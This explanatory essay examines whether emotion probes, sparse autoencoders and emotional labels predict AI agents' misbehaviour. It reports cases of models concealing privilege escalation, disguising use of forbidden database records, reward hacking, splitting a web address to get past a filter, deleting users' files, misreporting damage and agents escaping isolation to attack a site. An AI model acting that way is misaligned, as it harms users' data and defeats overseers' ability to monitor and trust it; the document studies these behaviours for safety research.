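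The satisfaction reading also has a simpler explanation. Emotion readings mostly follow the text at hand, a caution Anthropic repeats for Mythos Preview, and "satisfied" fits the confident conclusion the model was about to write. Likewise, the "sorry" reading rose in the broken-tool run as the model drafted and redrafted its apology. If the probes were picking up the character of the writing, the last phase of the proof is poor evidence for either view.

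Anthropic's study of task preferences is better evidence that the probes respond to circumstances. The researchers gave Claude models pairs of tasks, asked them to complete the one they preferred, and recorded emotion readings just before the model began its answer to each task. Across four models, preference correlated with the intensity of the emotion (0.35 to 0.43) but had no consistent relation to its pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). When the researchers instead asked Mythos Preview to pick the *most helpful* task, "desperate" had the highest positive correlation with its choices, at 0.48. Help matters most to people in desperate circumstances, so the probe was probably responding to their circumstances rather than to any desperation in the model. A high desperation reading would then predict that the model considers a task worth helping with, not that it will misbehave.

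### Calm before a destructive action

In another group of episodes, unpleasant emotions seem to reduce misbehaviour. Anthropic collected transcripts from internal use of its coding agent in which the model had taken destructive actions without authorisation, such as deleting files or changing a production database in response to a diagnostic question. The researchers cut each transcript off just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue it many times. Strengthening "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening "frustration" and "paranoia" had the opposite effect.

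The same pattern appeared without steering. Before destructive actions, readings for pleasant emotions were higher and readings for unpleasant emotions were lower than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think. The readings therefore carried some information about what the model would do next, but Anthropic reported average differences, not how well the readings would classify individual runs.

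Peiris sees a conflict between two results that Anthropic doesn't discuss together. Unpleasant emotion precedes reward hacking in one part of the document and restrains destructive action in another. She also notes that a third set of directions in the destructive-action experiment, for the traits "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", had the same effect as paranoia, although none of these traits is an emotion. She infers that all of these directions move the model into a careful, risk-aware context.

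That inference isn't secure, because different causes can work through the same intermediate step. Anthropic suggests that this step might be deliberation. The model was less likely to do damage if it deliberated before acting, and both the unpleasant emotions and the careful traits made it deliberate more. Anthropic explains the effect of the unpleasant emotions in emotional terms. People in a bad mood tend to ruminate and feel less able to act, and a model that has learned this pattern would stop and think when its representations of frustration are strong.

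The labels "positive" and "negative" also contribute to the conflict. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" are calm as well as pleasant, and "frustration" and "paranoia" are agitated as well as unpleasant, so the experiment can't show whether pleasantness or calmness made the model more destructive. Even if calmness was the cause, a simple emotional account wouldn't work, because weakening "calm" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 *increased* reward hacking. Calmness seems to restrain one kind of misbehaviour and encourage another, although the two results come from different models. A reviewer who learns that a model was calm therefore needs to know which kind of misbehaviour is involved before drawing any conclusion.

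### Concealment without emotion readings

Anthropic reported no emotion readings for the remaining episodes, which Peiris considers the most important for safety. It used two other tools instead. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them, rather than choosing them in advance, so an SAE can reveal concepts that no list of emotions would contain. An activation verbaliser is a version of the model trained to describe activations in short phrases. Its descriptions sometimes include made-up details, so Anthropic gives more weight to those that recur across several tokens.

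In one episode, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It inserted code into a configuration file that would run with privileges it was not supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. In a comment, the model gave the innocent explanation that this would keep later file comparisons clean. While the model ran the clean-up, a feature for strategic manipulation was active, and the verbaliser described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

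In the other episode, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search accidentally returned the answer to its task. The model submitted this figure without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspiciously precise. Features for avoiding suspicion and for manipulation were active as it did so. Both episodes come from earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final version.

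Peiris suggests that the model represents such situations along dimensions that emotion probes don't measure. She points out that the verbaliser described the cover-up in strategic terms, not emotional ones. That is true of the cover-up, but while the model was building its exploit, the verbaliser produced phrases like "OH WAIT - even better!", and Anthropic describes the model's state then as escalating excitement.

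Some SAE features are emotional too. In one training episode, the model was supposed to delete some files but had no tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Finding something with an SAE rather than an emotion probe therefore doesn't show that it is unemotional.

Anthropic published one measurement of how much the two toolkits overlap. It compared a feature for "unsafe and risky code" with the emotion directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. The ten closest emotions were all unpleasant and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", at 0.13. The overlap is probably real, because two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths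 of 0. But it is small. Any one of these emotion directions captures less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13 squared is about 0.017), though all 171 together might capture much more. Peiris notes that there are no such figures for the concealment features, though Anthropic could compute them without running the model again.

### Whether either view could be refuted

A defender of functional emotions can reply to the apparent conflict that different emotions have different effects. Desperate people cheat, relaxed people are careless and paranoid people double-check. The functional view never required unpleasant emotions in general to cause misbehaviour, and strengthening "sad" had already reduced blackmail in Sonnet 4.5. Peiris answers that this makes the emotional account hard to refute, because someone can find an emotion to match whatever a model does. If concealment turns out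 to involve no emotion, a defender can say that emotion doesn't drive concealment.

Her complaint is fair when people choose the emotion after seeing the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that a probe for "feeling bored" had unexpectedly flagged a case of reward hacking. A coding agent had found a finished reference solution in the project's history and used it without telling the user. As far as the report shows, nobody had predicted that boredom would be the emotion to watch, so saying that bored workers take shortcuts only explains the result afterwards. One flagged run also doesn't show that boredom predicts hacking in general.

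The situational account has the same weakness. Peiris presents it as a single mechanism, in which the model continues the pattern that suits its situation, but this can also explain any behaviour if people describe the situation afterwards. If a stuck agent cheats, they can say its options were narrowing, and if it apologises, as in the broken-tool run, they can say it had run out of options. Both accounts become testable once someone specifies the situation or emotion beforehand and says what behaviour should follow. The situational account has a practical advantage because a reviewer can often establish the situation without access to activations, by counting failed attempts or checking what the model had permission to do.

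Anthropic has shown in at least one case that a representation of circumstances can affect behaviour. In June, it built directions for "the assistant's code will be graded" by contrasting short prompts that did and did not mention grading, then suppressed them in a version of Claude Mythos 5. The model became less likely to advertise its good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. This changed how the model presented its behaviour, but didn't noticeably make it behave worse or better. The experiment therefore supports the general mechanism Peiris proposes, but not her explanation of the more serious episodes.

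### The proposed test

Peiris proposes running both kinds of probe on the same episodes, starting with the two cases of concealment. If the emotion probes stay flat while the SAE features for concealment are strongly active, the structure that matters for safety lies outside the emotion directions. If the emotion readings follow the SAE features, she would accept the emotional framing. The permissions episode allows a comparison within a single run. She expects the emotion probes to respond while the model builds its exploit and go flat during the cover-up. If the functional view is right, she thinks, they should respond throughout.

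Flat readings would be more informative than active ones. They would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to catch concealment by monitoring emotions, whichever theory is true. Active readings would not refute Peiris, because people also describe hiding something in emotional terms, such as guilt, nervousness or a thrill. By her own reasoning, some of that should show up on the emotion probes even if they are only picking up the situation. The functional view doesn't clearly predict a steady response throughout the episode either, since emotion readings change with the passage.

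A flat reading could also mean that the probe is bad. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) cites Jeong's finding that implementation choices can reduce agreement between studies to a correlation of 0.02 or 0.03, which is practically none. Researchers would need to show that the same probes respond elsewhere in the run, and they could check this in the excited phase of the permissions episode. SAEs can also miss things. Anthropic could not use SAE features to measure the model's awareness of being graded, which is the sort of circumstance Peiris has in mind, although other tools detected it.

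Peiris also wants to apply SAE features to the episodes of repeated failure, to see whether features associated with reward hacking activate before, during or after the rise in desperation. If they activate before or during it, she would treat desperation as a by-product of the situation. Timing alone can't establish that. People see a fire before they feel afraid, and the fear may still be what makes them run. To separate the effects of emotion and situation, researchers would have to change the model's representation of each while holding the other fixed. Peiris acknowledges that finding the right description of the model's internal structure would require experiments that intervene on it.

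Finally, she suggests using both toolkits on simulated strategic crises. She cites a study by Payne (2026) in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of such crises and never chose accommodation or withdrawal. If models escalate because stories about crises with few options usually escalate, then emotion probes might give no warning, and making the model calmer might change only its tone.

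Nobody seems to have published a run of the full test. Anthropic came closest in June, when researchers used emotion probes to flag several runs of Claude Mythos 5 and then examined those runs with the natural language autoencoder. Besides the "bored" case, a probe for "feeling resigned" flagged a long programming session that the model decided to wind down. The model's text never mentioned tiredness, but the autoencoder's descriptions at the decision points repeatedly did. In this case the two tools agreed on something close to an emotion. A probe for "feeling anxious" flagged a conversation with a furious user, but the autoencoder described the user as manipulative and abusive, which is a judgement about the situation.

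These cases can't settle the question, because Anthropic selected them when an emotion probe fired. The test needs misbehaviour selected in some other way, so that the emotion probes might not fire. The same document describes suitable episodes, including one in which the model split a web address into fragments to get past a filter, though its instructions forbade direct internet access. Anthropic reported the autoencoder's descriptions for that run but no emotion readings. It did the same in September for the Mythos 5.1 runs that its behavioural monitoring had flagged.

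Anthropic probably already has much of the necessary data. It ran probes on every transcript during most of the later training of Claude Mythos 5, including probes for emotions, dishonesty and reward hacking. It could count how often no emotion probe activated in runs where the model demonstrably cheated. That would give the share of cheating that an alarm based only on emotion probes would miss, and engineers could use the figure without first deciding what the emotion directions represent.

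## Views that need no inner state: role play, after-the-fact stories and useful shorthand

An agent that writes "I panicked" after deleting a database may simply be writing what a person in its position would write. On this view, the label is a story told afterwards that reflects how people talk about accidents, but doesn't explain why this one happened or predict what the agent will do next. A more forgiving view accepts that the word may match no state inside the model, but treats it as useful shorthand, much as "it wants my queen" is useful to someone playing a chess program. The shorthand is worth keeping only if it predicts behaviour well.

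### Role play

The best-known account of chatbots as role players is *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. A chatbot predicts text, so it writes what the assistant in a dialogue would plausibly say. People can use words like "wants" and "believes" for that character, as they would for Hamlet, without claiming that the predictor wants or believes anything.

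Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show why a model may not have settled on one part to play, whereas an actor normally knows his part. A human player picks an object at the start and answers questions about it. A model can play without picking an object, as long as each answer fits the earlier ones, and at the end it names one that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits.

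The same could happen when a user asks an agent why it deleted something. The model may have no particular cause stored, only a range of explanations that fit the conversation. The Replit agent gave two, panic and a mistaken belief that the command was safe. Anyone with access to the agent could test this by asking the question a hundred times from the same point in the conversation. If the agent gave several different causes, readers could learn little from the one in a screenshot. Even unanimous answers wouldn't show that the explanation was true, because the conversation might strongly suggest one story.

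An emotional label can still help predict what a model will do, even if the model is only playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a model playing a character who fights for survival could do as much harm as a person under real threat, if it can send emails or run commands. A model that has started to write like a panicking engineer may go on to do what panicking engineers do in stories. Calling it "panicked" would then be a reasonable way to forecast its behaviour, provided the role was visible before the model acted.

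The role-play account is close to the functional view, because a model can hardly keep up a character without representing something about it, and that representation may be an emotion direction. The main difference is that the role-play account gives no reason to read a first-person statement such as "I panicked" as testimony about the system that produced it.

### Explanations composed afterwards

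People also explain their conduct in ways that don't match its causes. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

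In another study, students who had first memorised word pairs including "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation, and the two were often very similar. They concluded that people asked why they did something usually rely on a shared theory about what makes people act, and rarely on direct knowledge of the cause. Their explanations can still be right, because the obvious cause is sometimes the real one.

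Language models have learned those shared theories from an enormous amount of text, and at least one experiment found a model using one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the approximate size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described adding the units and carrying the one instead of what it had actually done. Schools teach addition that way, so the explanation is a sensible guess about how anyone gets 95.

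The comparison with outsiders suggests a simple check on an agent's apology. A researcher could give a different model the same transcript up to the deletion, ask it why the agent acted, and compare the two explanations. If the other model also writes "it panicked", a reader of the transcript could have supplied the agent's explanation. Nobody seems to have published this check for a real incident.

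### Two apologies from autumn 2026

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of his working files. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian account whose title means "I broke something", he had asked it to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. The first ten of eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project called the "mirror", which contained 614 Windows junctions. These look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the computer, in this case the live files.

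While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted everything in the folders they pointed to. It removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. The deletion also wrecked the project's Git repository, the database of earlier versions that programmers use to undo mistakes. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, attributes the deletion to a clean-up script that the agent had written.

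The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message, and admitted, in the words of Fadilpašić's (2026) headline, *'I broke something'*. The public account relies on the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, so outsiders cannot check the sequence of commands.

The other apology came in early November. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) reports that Claude told him before he had noticed the loss, and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted it to try. Baude recovered all the files.

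The emotional part of the story came from another line, which Tom's Hardware quoted in the headline of *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. The agent told Baude that he was right to be angry and that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness". The wording suggests that the agent was replying to an angry message. If so, it reported the loss first and called itself careless only after Baude got angry, which is when a considerate character would do so.

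"Carelessness" fits both narrative accounts because it's what a contrite assistant would say and the first explanation an outsider would suggest for someone deleting a folder while changing page numbers. But it leaves out details that would help prevent a repeat, such as which command the agent ran and what it took those files to be. A careless person might have misread a file name, used too broad a pattern or tidied up without being asked, and each calls for a different remedy.

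Neither agent used an emotion word about itself in the lines the press quoted. "Humbled" comes from the Tom's Hardware headline. People who have been humbled tend to take more care for a while, so the word would help predict what a person does next. It gives no reason to expect more care from an agent that starts its next run with no memory of the last, unless somebody puts the incident into its instructions.

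The factual parts of these messages deserve more trust than the explanations, because the agent can see its commands and their output, and other people can check what it says. But retelling can change these parts too. In Sina's translation, Baude's agent says that the files have not yet been restored. In PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), a Polish report, it says that they can't be restored. If PC Format's version is right, the agent made the same false claim as the Replit agent, but if Sina's is right, its statement was accurate. We would need the original English to judge how far to trust this agent's damage reports.

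Tone is a poor guide to what went wrong. In another case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup, wiped it, and responded with "Sorry, typo". This agent and the one with the junctions both deleted something valuable after mistaking it for something disposable. That shared mistake is a better basis for a forecast than their apologies, which might make the first agent seem flippant and the second alarmed.

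### What "rogue" leaves out

The press often calls such agents "rogue". The word describes character, not emotion, but people use it in much the same way as emotional terms. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for clickbait headlines and obscures many important issues.

The 48,000 deleted files are a good example. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described an agent "going rogue on your own files", while SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gave the cause in its headline. From the second description, we can predict that the same agent is likely to do the same thing in any project where a folder due for deletion contains junctions, however calm the session has been, and unlikely to do so where there are none. An engineer can test that in an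 afternoon with some worthless files. The description also suggests having the clean-up script check for junctions. "Rogue" suggests the agent was out of control, although it was doing a clean-up that its task required.

Techdirt's own examples are different. They include an incident in which 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, according to an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR. About 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In another incident, agents impersonated a wiki's administrator by registering his user name with a Cyrillic lookalike in place of one Latin letter.

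"Rogue" is less misleading here, since these agents were getting around restrictions and not just misreading a folder. Describing the attack only as a flaw in a package repository that let agents leave messages would omit this behaviour, which is the part most likely to recur after someone fixed the flaw. So the complaint is strongest against using one word for both kinds of case, because someone who hears only that an agent "went rogue" can't tell whether to expect another file-system accident or another attempt to escape.

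Engineering descriptions can also be wrong. The junction story comes from the same developer's post as everything else, and part of it may well rest on the agent's own diagnosis. But unlike an emotional description, a claim about junctions is specific enough that somebody can check it and find out if it is false.

### Tests of what models report about themselves

If a model's statements about itself were just narrative, they should depend only on the text it has read and written. Changing the model's activations while leaving the text alone might make the statements stranger, but shouldn't make them more accurate. The main evidence against the narrative view comes from experiments of this kind.

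Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a set of these experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). He first used the subtraction method to find directions for about fifty concepts. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and on some trials he added one of the directions to its activations. On each trial, he asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injected thought, identified it, and detected it before it could have inferred the thought from its own writing.

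Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. It never reported an injection in 100 control trials without one. A model that only produced plausible stories about injected thoughts would have named the wrong concepts and reported injections in the control trials.

These figures make a positive report much more informative than a negative one. Suppose researchers run 100 trials with an injected concept and 100 without. The model reports an injection in 20 trials, correctly each time, and reports none in the other 180. Since 80 of those 180 trials did include an injection, there is still a 44% chance of an injection when the model reports none. An agent's statement that it felt no pressure would likewise be weak evidence, even if the agent detected pressure as well as Opus 4.1 detected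 injected concepts.

The absence of false alarms in Lindsey's experiment also does not carry over to incident interviews. Lindsey's question made it easy for the model to answer "no". But when a user who has just lost a database demands to know what the agent was thinking, the agent is unlikely to reply "nothing in particular", whatever was going on inside it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an agent explaining its past conduct. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally the model apologised and called the word an accident. When he added the direction for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant to write the word. Adding the direction for an unrelated word didn't have this effect. The text was the same in all cases, so the model's answer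 depended partly on its earlier internal state.

An agent questioned in the same session may have some access to its state at the time of the deletion, because a model can draw on what it computed for earlier tokens as long as they remain in the conversation. It loses that access if the software has since replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is common in long coding sessions.

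The same experiment gives the narrative view some support, because when the model accepted "bread" as its own, it sometimes made up a reason for having written it. It correctly reported a matching state, but its explanation of that state was false. An agent's apology could likewise combine some real access to whether it meant to run the command with an invented account of why.

In an earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether models can predict their own behaviour better than other models that have observed it. After being trained to predict its own responses in hypothetical situations, Llama 3 70B predicted a property of its response correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on records of Llama's behaviour, managed 31.8%. Nisbett and Wilson made the same comparison with outsiders, but here the insider did better. The advantage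 appeared on simple tasks, such as predicting the second character of an answer, but the researchers couldn't produce it on more complex ones, and predicting whether a model will wipe a database is closer to those.

Results from 2026 on emotion-like states are less encouraging. Martorell and Bianchi found that asking a model about its mood disturbed the states they were asking about. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, a model with an induced "pain" state hardly ever reported it without special training. The training worked, which shows that the information was available and that the untrained model's reports left it out.

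The purely narrative view is false as a claim about everything models say about themselves, but it remains the sensible starting point for any particular apology. The successful experiments involve strong artificial injections, single concepts and simple predictions, and even then the models miss most of what researchers inject. No experiment has shown a model correctly naming an emotion that arose on its own several steps earlier and led it to do something destructive.

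### The intentional stance

The word "panic" might still help someone predict what an agent will do even if the narrative view is right about that agent and no state inside it deserves the name. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a general version of this idea from the early 1970s onwards, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987).

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, a person uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature. The design stance takes less work. Someone who knows what an alarm clock is for can predict that it will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. From the intentional stance, a person treats the system as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the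 beliefs were true. Someone playing against a chess computer almost has to take the intentional stance, because the circuits are far too complicated to follow. Assuming that the computer wants to win and can see an undefended rook predicts its next move quite well.

Dennett thought that a system really has beliefs if people can predict it reliably and in detail in this way, because there is nothing more to having them. He thought the pattern that the predictor uses is there in the behaviour, so belief is not a fiction, and someone who followed every particle but missed the pattern would miss something real.

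The stance works well for the 48,000 files. The agent wanted to clear out the old test copy and believed that everything in those folders belonged to that copy. Anyone who knew this, even with no knowledge of activations, would have predicted the deletion. They would also have predicted that the agent would stop if it learned where the folders led, and would raise the alarm once it found out, which it did.

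Affective labels are a harder case for the intentional stance, because it assumes that a system acts sensibly on what it believes, and people usually say "panicked" when someone hasn't. If the Replit agent "panicked instead of thinking", as it put it, then predictions that assume rationality will fail. Dennett accepted that the stance fails when a system malfunctions, and that the predictor must then rely on how the system is built. A chess player can work out a good opponent's reply by assuming the opponent is rational, but learns little from hearing that the opponent has panicked, since there are many ways to play badly.

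So "panicked" works as shorthand only if it picks out a particular way of departing from sensible behaviour, one that recurs often enough for people to learn it. Long before language models, psychologists faced the question of whether emotion words can do this for a creature whose inner life is in doubt.

### Hebb's chimpanzees

In *Emotion In Man And Animal* (1946), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb described how staff at the Yerkes Laboratories of Primate Biology talked about their chimpanzees. Psychology had turned firmly against attributing human feelings to animals. For two years, the staff made a thorough attempt to describe the temperaments of the adult chimpanzees without using words for such feelings. They set up a formal experiment to record what each animal did, and hoped to derive the differences between individuals from the records.

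The result, in Hebb's words, was "an almost endless series of specific acts" that the staff could make no sense of. Openly human descriptions of the chimpanzees, such as friendly, shy or quick-tempered, worked much better, and let a new member of staff handle the animals more safely than would otherwise have been possible.

People who defend emotional descriptions can fairly cite this as a precedent, but the comparison was loose. Hebb gives no figures, and nobody tested whether newcomers who used the emotional descriptions were bitten less often than newcomers who used the records. The descriptions also came from people who had known the animals for years, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the vocabulary from the effect of that experience. A bare list of acts is also a weak alternative. A keeper who knew the animals could have written "attacks strangers, tolerates people she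 knows" without using an emotion word, and a newcomer might have found that just as helpful.

Most of the paper is about what the staff based their words on. Hebb used the laboratory's diaries, four staff members' descriptions of individual animals, and detailed records made while someone was attributing an emotion to the animal in view. The colony had 30 adolescent and adult chimpanzees, and the staff had observed all but two of them daily for 6 to 19 years.

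He found that the staff rarely named an emotion from what an animal was doing at that moment. "Shy", for example, meant that the chimpanzee avoided a person or another chimpanzee but avoided familiar ones less strongly. "Nervous" meant that it was temporarily easier to startle than usual. Both words describe a departure from the animal's normal behaviour, so using them correctly requires knowing what is normal for it. They also imply predictions, so someone who calls an animal shy is predicting that it will come forward when its regular keeper arrives.

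Two chimpanzees, Bimba and Pati, show how much depended on this background. Both attacked people. The staff unanimously put Bimba's attacks down to anger, and they put Pati's down to hatred. They remembered Bimba striking openly after some provocation and Pati attacking by stealth. When Hebb and his colleagues kept records, they did not find this difference. Bimba made more unprovoked attacks than Pati, though she also had more opportunities, and she fairly often lured her victim within reach by seeming friendly.

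Bimba and Pati differed in how they behaved between attacks. Bimba sought contact and enjoyed being petted, while Pati had a long history of viciousness and seldom tried to be friendly. The labels were useful because they summarised years of such behaviour. Someone who had only a perfect account of one attack couldn't have told whether the attacker was Bimba or Pati, or whether the animal would be safe to approach the next day. A reviewer with an incident report is in the same position, because the report describes a single incident.

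The staff also declined to name an emotion more often than not. After Shorty had been in the colony for two years, they still had no settled term for his mixture of friendliness and aggression. Frank, whom everyone trusted, one day spent two or three minutes getting a good grip on an attendant's arm and then bit it. The staff repeatedly discussed the attack and circumstances that might explain it, but nobody settled on an emotion. The labels could also fail, since the staff could not have predicted the attack from Frank's reputation as a friendly animal.

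With AI agents, people do nearly the reverse. An agent works without incident, then does something startling, and within days headline writers name its state of mind. By the Yerkes staff's standard, a first offence by an otherwise reliable agent doesn't justify such a name.

Hebb's view only partly belongs with those that need no inner state. He set consciousness aside, but he defined an emotion as a state of the nervous system, inferred from behaviour, that makes certain kinds of action more likely. One of his examples shows how to test for such a state when an animal gives no obvious sign of it. An experimenter had frightened a chimpanzee called Soda by showing her objects in a box. Later she would take her food, walk off without apparent haste and sit looking the other way. She might have been bored, but twice the lid of the box fell by accident, and each time she jumped at a noise that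 normally bothered her less. Though she looked calm, she was more easily alarmed than usual. Her keepers used the word "fear" without any theory of her brain, but Hebb thought the word was useful because something in her had changed.

He also doubted that individuals always know their own emotions best. He argued that children learn words such as "angry" from adults who can see only their behaviour, and that other people often recognise jealousy before the jealous person does. When observers agree with one another but the subject disagrees, people often trust the observers. A language model learned its emotion words from text, most of it about other people, so its claim to special authority about its own emotions seems even weaker.

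### What made the labels work, and what an incident report lacks

The Yerkes staff had known their animals for a long time. Hebb judged that an observer starts to recognise chimpanzee emotions only after several weeks, and becomes more confident over months. He thought that experiments showing people only a photograph or a few moments of behaviour had led psychologists to conclude wrongly that emotions were unrecognisable. Most public incident reports about AI have a similar limitation. They consist of a few screenshots from the worst minutes of a run, selected by someone who was upset.

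The animals were also stable individuals. Bimba in 1946 was the same animal that the keepers had known for years, and what they had learned about her temper still applied. "Claude" or "the Replit agent" may refer to a different model a few months later, with different instructions and tools. Because the name stays the same, people are tempted to apply the old system's reputation to the new one without evidence that it still fits. A single version of a model, however, is more constant than a chimpanzee. Its parameters don't change between runs, it doesn't age, and thousands of people may be using identical copies at once.

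The keepers learned by repeated observation which small signs were meaningful in each animal. One chimpanzee scratched itself when an experiment frustrated it, and repeated frustration gave it temper tantrums, so the scratching became a warning. Another moaned or grew restless instead. An "ugh" in an agent's working notes might be a warning in one model and a verbal habit in another, and only a comparison with many uneventful runs would show which it was. The developer who lost 48,218 files had ten successful tasks to compare with the eleventh. The only reported change by then was in the contents of a folder, and no one has reported a change in the agent's manner.

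The keepers also found out when they were wrong. A keeper who misjudged an animal might be bitten, and the laboratory's records showed what the staff had misremembered about Bimba. But someone who writes that an AI agent panicked seldom learns whether the word predicts anything, because nobody uses it to forecast the next hundred runs.

The companies that run these systems can still get much of what the incident report lacks. They hold many transcripts from the same version of a model and can find out what is normal for it. They can also return to the moment before the act and rerun it many times, which was impossible at Yerkes but which Anthropic did with its transcripts of destructive actions. If an agent deletes the files in 90 of 100 continuations, the deletion was typical for that agent in those circumstances, and "panicked" is the wrong word because it implies a lapse. If it deletes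 them in 2 of 100, something unusual happened in the original run, and it makes sense to ask what.

A language model learned to write from people, so its outward signs are human. Even with thousands of runs, observers would still recognise an emotion in it at once, before they had any evidence that its behaviour over time fits that emotion. A chimpanzee's outward signs differ from a person's. Its hair stands on end in both rage and fear, it may scream because food is coming, and a spluttering noise with its lips is usually friendly. Keepers had to learn these signs, and they recognised a human pattern only in how the animal behaved over months.

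## Does an internal warning sign appear before misbehaviour?

The Yerkes keepers learned that when one chimpanzee scratched itself, a tantrum might follow. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues have made the most direct search for a comparable sign inside language models. They measured task badness, their direction for "this task is going badly", turn by turn in three open models that had opportunities to cheat. The reading rose before a cheat in Qwen3.6-27B and, more weakly, in Gemma-4-31B. In GPT-OSS-20B it was about as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that went on to cheat, so it was not a useful warning sign.

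### What task badness measures

The direction comes from 1,774 short passages in which things are either "going well" or "going badly". Problems occur in both kinds, but effort helps only in the "going well" passages. In one of these, about getting software to build on a colleague's machine, a script can't find a path, the narrator corrects it, and the tests pass. In the "going badly" passage on the same topic, an error appears for the third time, and the fix for one set of tests breaks another.

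For each model, the researchers picked the layer where the direction best sorted stories that had not been used to build it. These were layer 51 in Qwen, 40 in Gemma and 16 in GPT-OSS. In GPT-OSS the direction worked only at the tokens that mark the boundary between turns, so they took one brief reading there at the start of each turn. In Qwen and Gemma they averaged the readings over the text the model wrote.

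They also looked at which words the task badness direction makes more likely. In Qwen these were mostly Chinese words for "unable" and "still cannot", and the words it made less likely included "finished" and "no problem". A desperation direction, built for comparison, made "panic" and "helpless" more likely. By this check, task badness represents the state of the work.

However, forbidding emotion words did not keep emotion out of the direction. The researchers split the direction into a combination of 53 emotion directions and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The emotional part made up 34% of the direction's squared length, whereas 53 unrelated directions would be expected to cover one or two per cent in a space of thousands of dimensions. Apparently, a story in which every repair fails conveys some distress even when the narrator writes in the style of a maintenance log.

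Another team found a similar direction, which is a reason to be careful with the name. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction that represents being on the right track. They used conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from scores of +1 and −1. They then compared Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after the words that satisfied the rule. On maths problems, the reading along this direction dropped right before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach.

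When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the value axis in their larger Qwen model, it had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with task badness, although one would expect the two to be roughly opposite. The rebuilt direction also failed to separate the going-well stories from the going-badly ones (AUROC 0.46). It may have been a poor copy, since it scored 0.71 on its own kind of test data, where the original had scored above 0.95. But if two directions that are both supposed to track how a task is going can be unrelated, we can't infer much from their names about what they will predict. For example, a low reading on the value axis tends to come before the model corrects itself, which is what its users would want.

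### Three opportunities to cheat

Most of the runs come from *ImpossibleBench*. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made its tasks impossible by having Claude Sonnet 4 edit the tests of ordinary programming tasks, for instance by adding a second copy of a test that expects a different answer. For the larger tasks, which come from real software projects, they then ran the known correct solution and discarded any task it could still pass. The agent gets up to ten submissions, with feedback on each failure.

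Repeated submissions make this setup a natural place to look for pressure that builds with failure. Across the models that Zhong and colleagues tested, however, allowing several submissions with feedback instead of one raised the average cheating rate only modestly, from 33% to 38%, and some of that increase may come from the extra chances to cheat.

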